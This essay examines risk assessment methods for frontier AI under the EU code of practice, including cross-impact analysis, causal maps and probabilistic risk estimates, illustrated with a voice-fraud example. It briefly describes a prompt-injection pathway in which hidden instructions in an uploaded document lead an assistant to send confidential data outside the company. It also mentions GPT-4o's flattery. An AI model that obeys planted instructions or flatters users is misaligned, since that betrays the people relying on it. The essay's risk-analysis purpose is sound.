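Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also compile a wider list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then decide which of those are systemic.

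The four fixed risks work as a checklist and would probably lead the developer of the voice model to consider criminals who phone a bank and pretend to be customers. A futures wheel could help the team trace the effects of those calls. If they become common, banks may stop accepting instructions by phone, and people who can't use a banking app would then find it harder to reach their money. The code suggests expert panels and community consultations as sources of information, and participants in either could draw the wheel.

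The wheel also provides evidence for the next decision. The code treats a risk's potential to set off other systemic risks or chain reactions as one sign that it is systemic. The wheel shows such connections, which a team with a plain list of risks would have to look for separately. The team can't use the wheel to determine whether a consequence is large enough to matter across the EU, or whether it is specific to the most advanced models.

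### Writing compatible scenarios

The code leaves the number of scenarios and their level of detail to the developer. Cross-impact balance can show which combinations of conditions would last. Suppose that software is poor at detecting fake voices, and that experts give these scores:

- Poor detection adds 2 to the score for common fraud.
- Open phone lines add 1 to the score for common fraud, and closed lines subtract 3.
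- Common fraud adds 2 to the score for closed lines.
- Rare fraud has no effect on the lines, because the experts expect banks not to reopen them.

Each score has the opposite sign for the opposite state. While the phone lines are open, common fraud scores 2 + 1 = +3, so fraud spreads and banks close the lines. Once the lines are closed, common fraud scores 2 − 3 = −1, so fraud becomes rare and the lines stay closed. The only consistent scenario is therefore rare fraud with closed lines.

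In the stable scenario, fraud losses fall, and the remaining harm is to customers who depended on the phone. A developer that tracked only fraud losses might conclude that the problem had gone away.

### Estimating probability and severity

The code defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. Signatories base this modelling on their scenarios, then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They may express the result as a label such as "moderate", as a cell in a grid such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or as ranges of probability and damage in euros. Bayesian networks have been tried most fully on cyber risk, where they indicate the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

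For the voice model, suppose the experts see a 60% chance that detection is poor in the first year and, if it is, a 50% chance that banks nevertheless keep their phone lines open all year. The probability of both is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Fraud would then cost €400 million, compared with €50 million otherwise. The expected loss is

0.3 × €400 million + 0.7 × €50 million = €155 million

A year of common fraud and open phone lines accounts for €120 million of this, or 77%. The cross-impact analysis excluded that combination because it would not last, but it can last long enough to cost a lot of money. If the developer had passed only the consistent scenario on to the network, the assessment would have left out most of the expected damage.

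A team should use the consistency check to sort scenarios into lasting and temporary ones, and model both. This is important because the code's stages follow an order, and a scenario that the team discards early is unlikely to come back later.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Signatories have to set acceptance criteria and explain them. If a model fails them, signatories must reduce the risk before going ahead, which can mean adding safeguards, restricting access or not releasing the model. They then repeat the assessment.

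Suppose the developer accepts at most a 10% chance of fraud losses above €300 million in the first year. The network puts that chance at 30%, so the model fails. If an inaudible watermark in the generated speech cut the chance of poor detection from 60% to 15%, the chance of such losses would fall to 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5%, and the model would pass. The consistency scores can't support either conclusion, because a total of +3 can't be converted into euros.

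The code also requires a safety margin for uncertainty. For example, the chance of poor detection with the watermark might be 25%, in which case the chance of a large loss would be 12.5% and the model would fail again. Signatories should consider, among other uncertainties, how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Cross-impact forecasts have almost no track record, so a developer that relies on them ought to leave a wide margin.

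There is a further mismatch in how the code defines the criteria. For the four fixed risks, signatories set tiers based mainly on what a model can do, and they may add estimates of risk. A tier might be "can imitate a person after hearing ten seconds of speech". A model would be in that tier whether or not banks accepted instructions by phone, though the danger would be much greater if they did. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make the general point that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. An advantage of capability tiers is that developers can measure them before release.

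Finally, signatories have to judge whether each risk is acceptable and whether the overall risk is. The code doesn't prescribe a way to combine the risks, but a cross-impact matrix with the risks as rows and columns could be useful. For example, cyberattacks that expose personal data would make voice fraud more convincing, so two risks that are each just below their limits might not be acceptable together.

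### Revising the map after release

After release, signatories gather information through methods such as user feedback, incident forms, conversations with affected groups, and monitoring of public forums. They must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it is comparable to one already assessed as safe. A map is useful at this stage because each arrow gives the developer something to monitor. The voice developer could track how many banks accept phone instructions, how much they lose to fake callers, and how many customers complain that they can't reach their accounts.

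These observations can also correct the scores. If banks reopened their phone lines after fraud fell, the experts' score of zero for the effect of rare fraud would be wrong. Changing it to +1 for open lines leaves no consistent scenario. The developer should then expect repeated waves of fraud, which call for different precautions than a permanent closure does.

Before releasing a model, signatories write a Model Report for the AI Office. The report has to include the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold, and they have to update it if one of those conditions occurs. They also have to update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. A developer could identify the conditions for its report by finding the scores and probabilities in its consequence map that would reverse its decision.

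The code comes closest to requiring a causal map in its rules on reporting serious incidents. Reports must describe the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to the harm, and the final report must analyse the root cause. A provider has 15 days to make a first report of serious harm to a person's health, including mental health, even if it only suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

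### Effects that may fall outside the code

Unlike an incident, the spread of emotional reliance on chatbots or a gradual fall in hiring may have no start date or victim. The code can still cover such effects, since its examples for the wider list of risks include public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and concentrations of power. But signatories only have to consider these examples, whereas they have to assess the four fixed risks in full.

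To count as a systemic risk, a slow social effect must also be specific to the most advanced models. GPT-4o's flattery may not qualify, because many weaker chatbots can flatter people too and the update was not an attempt to manipulate a population. A developer could argue on those grounds that emotional reliance is not a systemic risk. An opponent could reply that ChatGPT has an enormous audience, and the code lists a model's number of users among the sources of systemic risk.

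Call-centre jobs raise the same difficulty. If an older model can already answer most customers, a new one may add little, and the effect on jobs is hardly specific to the new model's capabilities. The drafters urged the Commission to confine the duties to risks specific to the frontier. This limit keeps the work manageable, but it lets a developer follow the code carefully without mapping the consequences that most of its users will notice.

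The European Commission seems to read the list as slightly broader than its four fixed items. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that providers must address. Further guidance could settle whether mental health or employment belongs on the list too.

### Other frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Under "Map", one of the framework's four functions, organisations describe the setting in which they will use a system, its purpose, its expected benefits and costs, and its likely effects on people and society. They also estimate how likely and how large each effect is. The function doesn't involve drawing a map of consequences, and neither cross-impact analysis nor causal mapping appears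 in the framework's list of outcomes.

ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, describes a cycle similar to the EU code's: identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, then monitor them. Touzet and colleagues consider it less relevant to advanced AI because it mainly covers risks to an organisation's own objectives. A company can meet its objectives while causing harm to people who are not its customers.

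The techniques appear in a companion standard, IEC 31010, whose 2019 edition lists 42 of them in ten groups. The group for analysing dependencies and interactions contains only causal mapping and cross-impact analysis. Bayesian networks are in the group for understanding consequences and likelihood. A signatory of the EU code that wants to use these methods can therefore cite an established standard, and the code states that signatories may be able to rely on international standards. However, a technique's inclusion in IEC 31010 doesn't show that it produces accurate forecasts.

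ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on how to carry out and document assessments of AI systems' impact on individuals and society. It covers when to do an assessment, who should be responsible, and what to record about the system, its setting, the people affected, and the foreseeable benefits and harms. Its clause headings don't include cross-impact or causal methods. An organisation could attach a consequence map to its assessment, but it could also complete the assessment from a brainstorming session.

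California's SB 53, a binding law in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law doesn't prescribe a modelling technique. Its "single incident" requirement also excludes the gradual effects that maps are good at tracing, such as a million people each losing $1,000 of income over several years, even though those losses would total $1 billion.

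### Tracing pathways from a model to society

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) offers a more detailed procedure. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate, for example, how a series of failures could damage the core of a nuclear reactor. They can divide a reactor into parts, such as pumps and valves, with known failure rates. An AI model has no comparable parts, so the paper's procedure starts from the model's traits.

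The traits that assessors examine fall into four categories: capabilities, knowledge of particular subjects, affordances (the tools, access and surroundings that enable a system to act), and the areas of life that the system could harm. Assessors take one trait at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and ask what new harms become possible. They then look at pairs of traits. This pairwise step resembles a cross-impact matrix, except that the rows and columns are mostly features of the system instead of events in society.

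Next, the assessors trace each pathway from trait to harm. In one example, a company's AI assistant can add outside documents to its knowledge base. An attacker submits a document with hidden instructions. When someone later asks an ordinary question, the assistant retrieves the document and sends confidential data to an outsider. Assessors also describe how a harm grows along the pathway. If many hospitals use similar diagnostic models, the same bias can affect the same group of patients at all of them.

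Assessors work in both directions. Working forwards from the voice model, they would arrive at the closed phone lines, as the futures wheel did. Working backwards from people who can't reach their money, they would also find branch closures and poor internet access, which the wheel leaves out because it shows only the consequences of one cause.

Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is sensible for a first assessment, since teams can't analyze a risk they haven't identified. Researchers could test whether the categories uncover more risks by giving the procedure to some teams and a plain checklist to others, then comparing what they find for the same model.

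Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, focus more on what happens after risks are identified. They argue that scenarios can't support a decision without estimates, but that estimates alone can't give a full picture of the risk. They reviewed the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries. All five combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. For AI, Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Under the EU code, by contrast, developers propose their own criteria.

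Touzet and colleagues' historical argument is weaker than their practical argument about decisions. Nuclear power and aviation became much safer, and they credit risk modelling with part of the improvement. But those industries also improved their equipment, training and incident reporting, so we can't tell from the overall trend how much the modelling contributed. The practical argument doesn't depend on that history, because a regulator with a limit of, say, one death per million users needs a risk estimate to compare with it.

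### Cost

The most obvious objection is that all this takes too long. SaferAI estimated eight weeks for a single scenario, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 only nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

The code reduces the burden on signatories by calling for assessments only as deep as the risk warrants, allowing small companies to write less detailed reports, and not requiring anyone to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. Reusing an existing map works for small updates. But when a model can do something new, the arrows that most need attention have no earlier work to reuse, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to treat them as unchanged.

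### False precision

A second objection is that numbers make guesses look like measurements. Wisakanto and colleagues respond by using broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. This is more honest, but the bands widen quickly along a chain. If a harm requires three steps, each with a probability between 1% and 10% given the steps before it, the whole chain has a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand.

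If the acceptance limit is one in ten thousand, the developer can't yet tell from that range whether the risk is acceptable, and the code's safety margin implies that it should not proceed on the present evidence. It can look for better evidence about one of the steps or add a safeguard. Replacing the range with the word "moderate" would obscure the uncertainty without reducing it. For effects such as trust in phone calls, where experts can't agree on what they are measuring, a qualitative map is still better than an invented probability.

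### Maps that justify a decision already made

The hardest objection to answer is that a developer may decide to release a model before drawing the map. The developer also chooses the scenarios, the experts and often the acceptance criteria. In the illustrative matrix for Mythos Preview, changing a single score from −2 to +2 removed the case for restricting access when there was no rival, and a company that wanted to release the model would have had a plausible argument for the +2.

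Wisakanto and colleagues describe a similar problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Because assessors are trying to show that the system is safe, they may define that use too narrowly and leave out inconvenient risks. A consequence map can be misused in the same way, and it may be more persuasive than a plain statement because readers tend to assume that a detailed diagram was the basis for the decision.

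A developer can make this harder for itself by fixing the map and the acceptance criteria before it sees the final test results, and by recording which results would lead it to withhold the model. It can also have outsiders set the disputed scores, or publish the outcome under both sides' scores. The code supports some of these measures. If the company follows the code's model arrangement, at least one executive who is not also in charge of research or products has to monitor systemic risk. In the Model Report, the company has to explain how it reached its decision and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision.

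The AI Office receives that report with almost no redactions. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Canada publishes the answers to its scored questionnaire, so a lawyer or journalist can challenge a particular answer. Under the EU code, an outside expert who would disagree with a developer's score of +2 would probably never learn of it.
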